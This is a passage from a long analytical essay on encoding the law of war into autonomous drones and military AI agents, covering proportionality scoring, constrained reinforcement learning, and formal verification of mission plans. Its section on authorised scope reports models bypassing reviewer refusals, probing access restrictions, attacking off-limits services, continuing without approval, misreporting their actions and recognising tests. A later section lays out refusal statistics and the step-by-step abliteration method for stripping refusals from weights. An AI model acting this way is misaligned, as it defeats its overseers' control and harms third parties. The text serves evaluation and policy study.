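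Zurek, Kwik and van Engers want explicit formulas for the legal tests so that people can see why an attack passed or failed, though less transparent methods, such as neural networks, could supply the scores that go into them. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023) describes two possible sources for these scores. Experts could write a formula using weapon data and numbers of people, or human annotators could score many possible outcomes and a machine-learning system could learn to imitate them. The researchers consider this scoring the main difficulty. Five civilian deaths are clearly less bad than ten, but it is less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. They describe a design, not a working weapon, and take for granted a component that filters out protected people and objects.

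The later paper also contains what is almost certainly a slip. It replaces harm with a score for the well-being of civilians, which falls as harm rises, and an attack passes its proportionality test if

military advantage ≤ p × civilian well-being

This inequality makes an attack harder to justify as the target becomes more valuable, and it easily permits an attack that achieves almost nothing. The law and the group's earlier formula do the opposite. The error is harmless in a paper, but in a weapon's checker it would approve the least justified attacks and refuse the most justified ones.

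Software can find some mistakes in a set of rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes this for civilian systems, such as an assistive agent called ALMI. Once the rules are in a formal language, a model checker, a program that explores every case in a formal model, looks for conflicts and redundancies. Two rules conflict if no agent could always obey both, and a rule is redundant if obeying another one always satisfies it. Another tool, LEGOS, examines the whole set of rules at once.

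Similar analysis might expose a weakness in the checkpoint rules. The planner must identify strangers before it escalates, and it must keep its distance until it has verified their identity and intent. If its cameras can't identify anyone from that distance, it can only watch. But these tools would probably miss the reversed inequality, because a wrong rule can be consistent with all the others.

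Engineers would have to catch that kind of error by testing the rules on known cases, and the tests can be wrong too. In the Fluffy example, the rules gave the right answer in all five scenarios, but the original tests wrongly reported failures because they required every rule output to equal one particular conclusion. A test that approves a faulty rule would be much more dangerous. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have built mission ontologies, formal vocabularies that give terms in a mission plan a fixed meaning. These are more relevant to proving that plans are correct.

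### The argument that proportionality cannot be coded

Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt AI could ever apply these rules, usually because the decisions involve so many subjective variables. The argument runs as follows:

1. A checker needs a measure of the expected harm to civilians.
2. It needs a measure of the expected military advantage.
3. It needs a rule for when the harm is excessive relative to the advantage.
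4. Neither the law nor expert opinion supplies that rule.
5. A designer who invents one in advance cannot foresee every situation in which the machine will apply it.
6. So a program can at most apply its designer's opinion about proportionality, and not proportionality itself.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that military AI rarely includes safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation, and that building them in is "arguably" not technically possible. The second claim seems too strong for collateral damage. Zurek and colleagues point out that militaries already use software to forecast civilian harm, and that it can be highly accurate when planners have time. Such forecasts can still be badly wrong if, for example, a family moves into a building overnight.

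Military advantage is harder to represent because it depends on plans that the drone may not have information about and that can change during its flight. Zurek and colleagues treat it as a combination of narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption to the enemy, but someone still has to decide how much each value counts.

The strongest evidence for premise 4 is an experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others gave people two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The resulting paper, *Unreliable protection* (2020),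 concludes that neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable convergence. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of p, the coefficient that would convert military value into permitted casualties, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

The experiment used only two invented scenarios, and officers who shared the same intelligence and training might agree more. People who disagree about whether 5 or 15 deaths would be excessive may still agree that 500 would be. The law needs only this looser kind of agreement, because its standard is what a reasonable commander could have decided, and reasonable commanders can differ. A machine would only need to use a value of p within the range that reasonable people accept.

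The findings are also a problem for those who would leave proportionality to people, because if experts disagree this much, human judgment protects civilians unevenly too. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance at all. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on character instead of rules and is even harder to code than a ratio.

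For premise 5, Nallur notes that the designer of a rule-based system must choose the rules in advance, so the system will struggle with situations nobody anticipated. He concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. He was writing in 2020, and language models can now produce an argument about almost any situation. But a fluent argument isn't evidence of a correct judgment, and these models are difficult to test on proportionality when experts can't agree on the answers.

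The conclusion follows if "coding proportionality" means reproducing the full legal judgment. But a machine might still keep its attacks proportionate by following a stricter and simpler rule.

### Replies to the argument

One such rule caps expected harm to civilians and their property at zero. Zero harm cannot be excessive, so the drone can obey the proportionality rule without estimating military advantage or choosing p, though it still needs an accurate forecast of harm. Arkin makes a related argument about uncertain targets in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Soldiers may shoot first because they fear for their lives, but a robot does not need to protect itself and can wait until the target is confirmed.

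With a zero ceiling, the drone gives up many lawful attacks. It would have let the convoy beside the taxi escape, and an enemy who learned of the limit could park next to a taxi on purpose. The reply also works much less well for a ship's gun, because holding fire puts the crew in danger.

A commander could instead supply the judgment before the mission. Arkin's necessity levels work this way, as does the US military's non-combatant casualty value, a preset threshold for civilian harm that *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses to assess the targeting choices of language models. Zurek and colleagues describe delegation as making the human decision earlier, and they leave the commander legally responsible for the result. This deals with most of premise 4, since the commander's value only has to be reasonable. But it makes premise 5 a bigger problem on long missions. If the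 river crossing is cancelled while the drone is in the air, the truck's value falls but the drone keeps using the old one. Short missions and a value that expires would reduce this problem.

Scores learned from annotators are a weaker form of the same idea. The annotators never see the actual target, and nobody at the scene exercises judgment. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this counts as human control.

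Arkin's broader reply is that robots don't need to be perfect, only better than soldiers. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq:

- About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging Iraqi property unnecessarily.
- Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

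Mistreatment was more common among troops with high levels of anger, which a robot would not feel. Arkin also mentions the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He suggests this happened partly because people under stress ignored information that did not fit their expectations.

This is a good reason to consider machines for duties that soldiers break out of fear or rage. It is a much weaker reason to use them for proportionality judgments, where the difficulty is weighing two unlike things, and staying calm doesn't settle how much weight each should get. The comparison is also one-sided, because Arkin has figures for soldiers and none for robots. He accepts that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed, and lists turning international protocols into machine-usable form among the "daunting problems remaining".

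Assaad and Dorsey cite reports that Israeli target-recommendation software in Gaza contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because it was inaccurate and produced so many targets. That software advised people and was not an ethical governor, so the reports don't refute Arkin's design. They do show that removing human emotion from one step need not make the whole process more humane. Matching soldiers' ethical standards may not be enough either. In Arkin's survey for the Army, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, though the typical respondent was a young, educated Western man with a positive attitude to robots.

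Drafters can also leave the standard untranslated and attach a checkable rule to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this the paired method. Its example is an agent that must act "as a good agent" and must also call home five times a day for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The call-home rule doesn't define "good agent". A military version could pair "take all feasible precautions" with "obtain an operator's confirmation within the last sixty seconds before release, or hold fire".

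The parties can also name an evaluator, a person or an AI model, to check each act against the standard before it happens. If an act satisfies the coded rule but seems to break the standard, the system can refer it to a responsible person. If a dispute arises later, the ordinary-language standard prevails over the code by default.

However, the method comes from contracts, where the coded rule binds both sides because both agreed to it, and the civilians near a target have made no such agreement. A commander whose drone followed the paired rule perfectly would still have to show that the attack was lawful. A drone that has lost its radio link can't refer a doubtful case to anyone, so its only safe response is to hold fire.

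## Constraint learning, or limits taught in training

Training seems to offer a way to handle limits that nobody can write as a formula, such as the rule against attacking people who surrender, but "constraint learning" covers two different tasks. Engineers may state the limit themselves and train a drone to do its job within it, or they may show the drone how experienced pilots behave and have it infer what those pilots are forbidden to do.

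### Why a penalty is not a limit

Training within stated limits mostly uses reinforcement learning. The software acts in a simulator many thousands of times, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses the drone's next action based on what it senses.

The simplest way to add a limit is to subtract points for breaking it. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) did this in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator for dogfights between F-16 and A-4 jets. They trained separate policies for attacking, getting behind an enemy and escaping, and a commander policy that picks one of the three for each aircraft in a three-against-three fight. The attack policy earns between 1 and 10 points for destroying an enemy,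 and earns the most for a shot from directly behind. It loses 0.1 points for every shot, and 5 points if the aircraft hits the ground, is destroyed by an opponent or leaves the map.

Leaving the map is the closest thing in this simulator to breaking the area rule. On this scale, a manoeuvre that raises the chance of a perfect kill by 10 percentage points adds one point to the expected score, so it is worthwhile even if it also raises the chance of leaving the map by 19 percentage points, which subtracts 0.95. This scoring suits its aim of training good dogfighters, but it sets a weak limit because a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty for a breach. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, makes the same objection to combining reward and penalty into one score. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the designer has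 to guess the right size, and a penalty that is far too large teaches a drone never to fire.

### A limit on the average

Engineers who want an actual limit keep the cost of breaches separate from the reward. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. If J_r is the total reward that a policy π earns on average per mission, and J_c is its average total cost, the problem is:

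maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose a mission's cost is 1 if a weapon lands outside the area and 0 otherwise. Then J_c is the probability that a mission includes a breach, and d = 0.05 allows breaches in up to 5% of missions.

The most common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on the cost and adjusts the price during training. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, gives the usual form:

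minimise over π, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − d)

In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Fly a batch of simulated missions with the current policy.
2. Calculate the average reward and the average cost.
3. Change the policy slightly so that reward minus λ times cost goes up.
4. Raise λ if the average cost was above d, and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost was under d.

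*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies this method to drones that must avoid obstacles. One neural network predicts future reward and another predicts future cost, so training can discourage a move that makes a collision likely several seconds later.

A small example shows what such a limit allows. Suppose the drone can learn two policies. The safe one earns 10 per mission and never breaks the area rule. The risky one earns 20 and breaks it in 10% of missions. The limit is 5%. If the drone uses the risky policy in a fraction q of its missions, then:

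average reward = 10 + 10q

breach rate = 0.10q, which must be at most 0.05, so q ≤ 0.5

The best permitted solution is to use each policy half the time. It earns 15 and breaks the rule in exactly 5% of missions. Over 1,000 missions that means about 50 breaches, all of them in the 500 missions flown with the risky policy. Training has worked, since the mixture satisfies the limit the engineers set. But a commander told that the drone "was trained to respect its boundary" would probably not expect it to fly half its missions with a one-in-ten chance of a breach.

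The same example explains why the training can be unstable. At a penalty of 100 per breach, the two policies are equally good, because the risky one's extra 10 points cover its expected penalty of 10. At 99 the risky policy scores higher, and at 101 the safe one does. Training can therefore swing back and forth between them, and *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) lists overshooting the limit and oscillation as weaknesses of the method. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that a policy may break the limit during training if λ is too low, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too high. Breaches during training are harmless in a simulator but not on a test range.

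Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids setting a penalty by trial and error. At each update the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, where its estimates of reward and cost are still reliable. Among these it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within d. If none qualifies, it takes a step that lowers the cost. The survey describes every update as safe, which slightly overstates the guarantee. The theorem behind the method only bounds how far one update can overshoot the limit, and practical versions rely on approximations. The limit still applies to the average cost, so the method would accept the same half-and-half mixture.

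### Stricter limits

One remedy is to set d to zero. Since a cost can't be negative, an average of zero means no breaches at all, and in the example only the safe policy qualifies. But if a freak gust can push any weapon over the boundary, only a policy that never fires has a true average of zero, and λ keeps rising until the drone learns never to fire. Training also only estimates the average from a finite batch. A drone that breaks the rule once in 10,000 missions has a 90% chance of showing no breach in a batch of 1,000.

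A limit can also apply to every situation instead of the whole mission. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version of the Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each situation s, so that the expected cost from there onward must stay within d. This rules out the mixture in the example, because once the drone has set out on a risky mission, its expected cost is 10%, twice the limit. But training must now find the right multiplier for every situation, including rare ones.

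The quadrotor study uses another variant, which constrains a smooth measure dominated by the worst moments of the flight. Its designers were worried that a limit on total cost over a flight permits brief violations, and near obstacles a brief violation may be a crash. A drone that spends 99 seconds well clear of a wall and one second hitting it can still have a low average cost.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected, probabilistic and state-wise quantities. Anyone who claims that a drone "learned" the hospital rule should say which kind of limit applied in training and what the threshold d was.

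### A drone study with limits in training

*Hallucination-Aware Generative Pretrained Transformer for Cooperative Aerial Mobility Control* (Ahn, Oh and colleagues, 2025) combines cost limits with language models to run a fleet of delivery drones. The task is civilian, but military drones also need limits of this kind, such as battery reserves and no-fly zones.

Ten simulated drones start at a warehouse in the middle of a 1,000-by-1,000-metre city grid, and each run lasts up to 300 time steps. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o assigns each drone to one of four sectors, and a smaller version of the model plans each drone's route. Language models sometimes propose nonsensical plans, such as visiting the same customer twice, so a reinforcement-learning component checks each proposal. The researchers trained this component with a Lagrange multiplier for every limit and a small penalty for departing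 from the language model's plan. The component replaces any proposal that breaks a limit with a safe alternative, so it is an enforcing monitor as well as a trained policy.

In the researchers' tests, this system cut mean battery consumption by a fifth compared with the language models alone, from 76.4 to 61.1, and raised the delivery success rate from 98% to 100%.

The constrained drones did their job at least as well as the unconstrained ones, which is encouraging evidence that limits need not reduce performance. The results are much weaker evidence that the drones obey the limits, because battery use and deliveries don't measure how often a drone entered a no-fly zone. The baseline had neither the constrained training nor the override, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The simulated aircraft also weigh 1,815 kg and fly at about 74 metres per second, fast enough to cross the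 whole city in 14 seconds. Ahn and colleagues describe the result as a "formal" safety guarantee, but the training limits only average cost. Any firmer guarantee has to come from the override, which is only as reliable as its battery and position readings.

### Inferring the limits from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning starts from recordings of people who already respect the limits. The engineers assume they know what those people were trying to achieve, for example reaching a patrol area quickly and with little fuel. They then proceed as follows:

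1. Calculate which routes someone with that goal and no limits would choose.
2. Compare these with the routes the pilots actually flew.
3. Look for a place or an action that the calculation favours and the pilots never chose.
4. Add a ban on it, and repeat until the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

A common version assumes that pilots choose better routes more often, but not always. A route τ with reward R(τ) then has the probability

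P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / (sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes)

Banning a route that nobody flew makes the sum smaller, which makes every recorded flight more probable. So the algorithm looks for the ban that removes the most tempting routes without ruling out any recorded flight.

Suppose ten pilots flew to the same area and all went over a ridge instead of through a valley. If the valley is just as good a route, an unrestricted pilot would take it half the time. The chance that all ten would avoid it is then about 0.1%, so their flights are strong evidence of a ban. But if the valley is slow and an unrestricted pilot would take it only 5% of the time, the chance that all ten would avoid it is 60%, and their flights are barely evidence of a ban.

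The inferred limit depends heavily on what the engineers assumed about the pilots' goals. If they have to infer the goals as well, recording more flights of the same kind won't help, because a strong enough dislike of the valley would produce the same flights as a ban on entering it. The two explanations lead to different behavior only in new circumstances. If an enemy convoy shows up in the valley, a drone that learned "the valley is slow" will fly in, while one that learned "the valley is forbidden" will stay out, and the engineers can't tell from the recordings which drone is wrong.

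Even if the algorithm correctly finds a ban, it may get its scope wrong. The pilots may have stayed out of the valley because there was a hospital in it. A drone that learned only to avoid the valley would stop protecting the hospital if the hospital moved to the next village. Or the pilots may have been following a rule of engagement that has since expired, and the drone would keep obeying it.

Recordings from war also include people breaking the rules, as some troops admitted doing in the Army survey that Arkin cites. Lawyers could remove unlawful acts from the recordings first, or label examples as permitted or forbidden so that the algorithm also learns from the forbidden ones. But then the limit comes from the lawyers' labels, and the quality of the result depends on whether the lawyers agree. Asking the pilots why they avoided the valley would often be easier than any of this. Inverse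 constraint learning is most useful where people reliably act on a limit that they can't explain, such as when a soldier recognises that someone is surrendering.

### Bounds that lapse

Learning theory can say how many examples a learned rule needs. Suppose that the algorithm chooses among a fixed set of H candidate rules and picks one that agrees with all n examples. A particular candidate that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate gets through is therefore less than H × e^(−εn). To keep that below δ, the engineers need

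n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 1,000 candidates, an error rate of at most 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 990 examples. Testing a single finished rule to the same standard takes about 300, as in the 3/n formula above. The other 690 are needed because the examples are also used to choose the rule, and with enough candidates one of them may fit by luck. A neural network has far more than 1,000 candidates, so this formula gives useless numbers for it, and engineers usually test the finished policy on fresh cases instead.

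Like any test result, both bounds hold only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a drone breaks the surrender rule in 0.2% of engagements in open country and 20% in towns, and that 1% of its test engagements were in towns. Its overall rate in testing is about 0.4%, below a 1% limit. If half of its engagements later take place in towns, the rate rises to about 10%, although the drone has not changed. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs might pick up the shift, but it can't be detected from the bound alone.

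The enemy can also cause the change deliberately. Selmonaj and colleagues gave their simulated jets varied opponents, and in the last stage the commander policy faced aircraft that attacked 40% of the time, manoeuvred for position 40% and fled 20%. But those opponents used policies from the same training process. A real adversary would look for tactics that the training left out, so conditions in war are likely to be worse than a random sample would suggest.

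### Language models and written principles

Language models learn limits from people in two main ways. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one people prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. With written principles, developers write a document describing how the model should behave and train it on examples of those principles in use. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to understand the Spec through many varied examples of how it applies in real situations, aiming to develop judgment that carries over to new ones.

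This combines both kinds of constraint learning. People state the limits in ordinary language, and the model must learn from the examples what "get approval before consequential actions" covers. Neither method alone sets a breach rate like d.

Staff agents will have to know the law of war as well as general good conduct. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Even the strongest models scored lower on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

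In one of the questions behind these scores, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and the model must choose the main constraint on it. The correct answer restates the duties of proportionality and precaution, so a model can get it right by recalling the legal text. The model doesn't have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, and its answer can't show whether an agent would follow the rule in the middle of a long task.

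### Staying within authorised scope

An agent's most basic limit is its scope, the set of actions its user has authorised. A staff agent assigned to summarise drone footage exceeds its scope if it also redirects the drone. The best recent evidence comes from software and office work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outside safeguards that normally surround the models.

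| Test (at maximum reasoning effort, where OpenAI states it) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by a reviewing model | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service planted near a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same office tasks, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

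This is a large improvement in one generation. Some of it appeared in tests that OpenAI built after training finished, which suggests that the model learned something more general than the training examples. Ignoring a warning 19% of the time is still a high rate, although most of those situations were low-stakes. The office tasks were adversarial by design, so failures in ordinary use should be rarer.

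OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found some failures that OpenAI's tests missed. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in scope, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software used by others. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind, the reverse of the ranking in OpenAI's tests.

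The fall from 12% to 0.4% is good news for military users, because it means that one clear sentence in the instructions can prevent most of the failures, and staff can change a sentence in minutes. Still, two failures in 500 runs only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.3%. A staff officer also can't list every forbidden action in advance, so the 12% figure may be more relevant to limits that nobody thought to mention. Astra's written reasoning often discussed its scope before Astra exceeded it, so the failures did not come from overlooking the limit. In many runs it asked the user for permission, and in some it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

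Another problem is that models can often detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned this in about half of its runs at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In the UK tests, this awareness may have had the opposite effect, with Astra attacking because it had correctly identified the targets as fake. A commander needs counts from mundane tasks, but only as evidence about similar tasks. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far for this purpose when it rejects any general claim about alignment that rests on such counts.

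The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, performed worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes carried on without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. However, it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. Jain said that balancing the two was difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

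That is the trade-off between reward and cost from the constrained decision problem, but here nobody can write down the cost exactly. It also means evidence about one version does not carry over to the next, even if both come from the same company and have the same written principles, so a military that updates its staff agents every few months would have to repeat the tests each time.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had first cut off their internet access. OpenAI wanted a limit that did not depend on what the models had learned about staying in scope.

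### Refusing legitimate requests

Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. They tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on these questions. Among the public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% outright and gave evasive answers to another 12.8%, while GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2%.

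In the ARMOR tests, by contrast, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The rates differ mostly because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues had checked theirs to remove violent content that might trigger a refusal. So 98.2% overstates how often a staff agent would refuse everyday work, and 1.7% understates how often it would refuse work that concerns killing, which is most of the work in a targeting cell. Even in the ARMOR tests, terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals in some models, including on questions about when a weapon may fire.

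These refusals are the same kind of constraint learning failure as the valley example. The models learned a limit from examples of harmful requests, but it is wider than their developers presumably intended and covers questions a soldier may lawfully ask.

FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company EdgeRunner AI builds military models, want refusals eliminated altogether. They tried a technique called abliteration on one of their own models:

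1. Feed the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.
2. Subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction r in the space of activations that goes with refusing.
3. Remove that direction from the weight matrices W that write to the model's internal state, by replacing W with W − r rᵀ W, where r has length 1.

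The model went from answering 3.0% of the veterans' questions to answering 69.5%, and its performance on other military tasks fell by only 2% on average.

The method removes a crude limit with few side effects, which a commander could welcome, but it works for anyone who has a copy of the weights, including an enemy who captures a drone with a model on board. The procedure finds the direction from general lists of harmful and harmless prompts, so it probably weakens refusals of unlawful requests as well as lawful ones. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but a staff agent trained for zero refusals would draft a plan to shell a hospital as it would any other plan, and a person or another program would have to catch it.

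### The four rules in training

A short program that compares the impact point with a map can enforce the area rule more reliably than training can. Training still helps, because a drone that trained with a boundary learns to approach targets from angles that keep its shots inside, so an enforcing monitor has fewer attacks to block. The boundary should be an input to the policy, and training should use thousands of different boundaries, because otherwise staff would have to retrain the drone for every mission.

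The hospital list can be an input in the same way, but the drone may learn a stand-in for the rule. If every hospital in the simulator is a large building with a red cross on the roof, the policy may learn to avoid those roofs and ignore the list, and then bomb a listed clinic in an ordinary house. Training can also help protect hospitals that aren't on the list. Software trained to recognise hospitals from the air might spot a field hospital that opened yesterday. If engineers only let it veto attacks and never approve them, its mistakes may block attacks on legitimate targets but won't cause attacks on hospitals.

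The surrender rule is the strongest case for training. In a simulator, the programmers decide who is surrendering, so they can penalise every breach without a formula for what surrender looks like, and the drone learns the visual signs itself. But it learns only the signs of simulated surrender. Nallur points out that a machine can learn ethical behaviour only from what it can observe. The drone may not be able to detect a raised hand that covers three pixels. A limit on average cost also requires someone to choose d, which here is the permitted number of surrendering people attacked per thousand missions. It is hard to imagine a commander approving that number, though training with a simple penalty also sets one implicitly.

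A limit on the average suits the proportionality rule least, because the law judges each attack separately. Engineers could set a limit for each strike instead, but they would again need a measure of "excessive". They could also train the software on past strikes that commanders approved, so that it infers where the commanders drew the line. But officers from different armies disagree about that line, as the experiment described earlier found, so the rule the software learned would depend on whose files it trained on.

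## Formal verification of plans, software and neural networks

Tests can only estimate how often a trained drone breaks a limit, whereas formal verification is meant to prove that the drone cannot break it in any case the mathematical model covers. Engineers can apply it to a mission plan, to the drone's software and to its neural networks, but they can prove far more about a plan with ten steps than about a network with ten million parameters.

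### Searching every path of a small plan

Suppose the patrolling drone's plan has four phases. It searches, tracks a truck, releases a guided missile that follows the truck, and returns to base. For the area rule the truck's position matters too, and a first model only records whether the truck is inside or outside the area. Four phases and two positions make eight possible states. These rules determine which state can follow which:

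- Until the drone releases the missile, the truck can drive into or out of the area.
- A searching drone starts to track the truck if the truck is inside.
- A tracking drone releases as soon as its aim is steady, and goes back to searching if it loses the truck.
- The drone returns to base after a release, or from a search when its fuel runs low.

The area rule now says that the drone must never reach the state "release, truck outside". A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and so on until no new ones appear:

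1. At the start, the drone is searching and the truck is outside.
2. After one step, the truck may have driven in, or the drone may have turned for home.
3. After two steps, the drone may be tracking a truck that is inside.
4. After three steps, the drone may have released at a truck inside, or it may be tracking a truck that has driven out again.
5. After four steps, the drone may have released at a truck outside.

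The last state breaks the rule, and the program prints the path that led to it, called a counterexample. The counterexample shows that the designer checked the boundary when tracking began but not at the moment of release. Test pilots would find this mistake only if someone thought to drive the truck back out at the right moment.

The designer can repair the plan by allowing release only when the truck is inside the area. The model checker then finds no path to the forbidden state, but only because the model treats release and impact as the same moment. If the model lets the truck keep driving while the missile is in the air, the checker finds a new counterexample. The designer therefore divides the area into a core and a 300-metre strip along the boundary, allows release only at trucks in the core, and assumes that no truck can cross the strip before the missile lands. The search now reaches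 11 of the model's 12 states, all except "release, truck outside", which proves the area rule for the model.

The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of drones. Eight drones with 12 states each have about 430 million combined states, and twenty have about 4 × 10²¹. Model checkers can treat many similar states as one, but the number of states remains their main limit.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no program can list them all, but theorem proving can cover infinitely many of them by reasoning with symbols. Let d be the truck's distance from the boundary at release, v its top speed and T the missile's longest flight time. The truck moves at most vT before impact, so if d > vT it is still inside the boundary. For a truck that can do 20 metres per second and a missile that flies for up to 15 seconds, the margin is 300 metres, or 310 if the drone's estimate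 of the truck's position may be ten metres off. A theorem prover checks every step of such an argument mechanically, but people usually have to find the argument, which can take years for real software. A model checker needs no help once engineers have written the model.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a checker that explores every run of the actual program instead of a separate model. This avoids errors in modelling the software, though engineers still have to model its surroundings.

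### Naval missions with a third exit

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on verifiable missions for robots for more than twenty years. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) divide a robot's control into three levels modeled on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out commands such as a rudder angle. The middle level runs tasks such as an area search. The top level, like the ship's commander, decides which task comes next, and the researchers place most ethical control there.

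At the top level, a mission is a graph of goals, and each goal has up to three exits. The robot takes the "succeed" exit when it achieves the goal, and the "fail" exit only after an irrecoverable failure. It takes the "constraint" exit when it recognises that the goal has become incompatible with an ethical constraint. The constraint exit is separate because it often leads to a different next step. For example, a drone should fly home if its camera fails, but if its target is driving towards a hospital, it might look for another target or ask its commander.

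Such a graph is small enough to search completely. A mission with ten goals, three exits from each and no loops has at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes. The team used to restrict loops because they made proofs difficult, but now allows them if a timeout ensures that the mission ends.

To check a mission, the team translates it into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, vehicles, goals and constraints. The constraints can come from ethics, doctrine or a commander's orders. For example, a constraint might require the robot to consult a person before using lethal force. The ontology records which vehicle can carry out each goal and which can identify an imminent breach of each constraint. Logic software can then verify that the vehicles are capable of the goals, that no vehicle breaks a constraint on any route through the mission, and that at least one route might achieve the goals, since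 a mission that achieves nothing could otherwise pass.

All of this depends on the entries for what a vehicle can identify. If an officer records that the drone can recognise surrender, every proof assumes that it can. Brutzman and colleagues explicitly assume that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to notice an imminent breach. The conditions that define a breach are not in the model but appear in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. The researchers also assume that whoever wrote the plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. Their earlier sea trials with the underwater vehicles Phoenix and Aries gave them experience in controlling robots, but the paper reports no measurements of how reliably a robot recognises a constraint.

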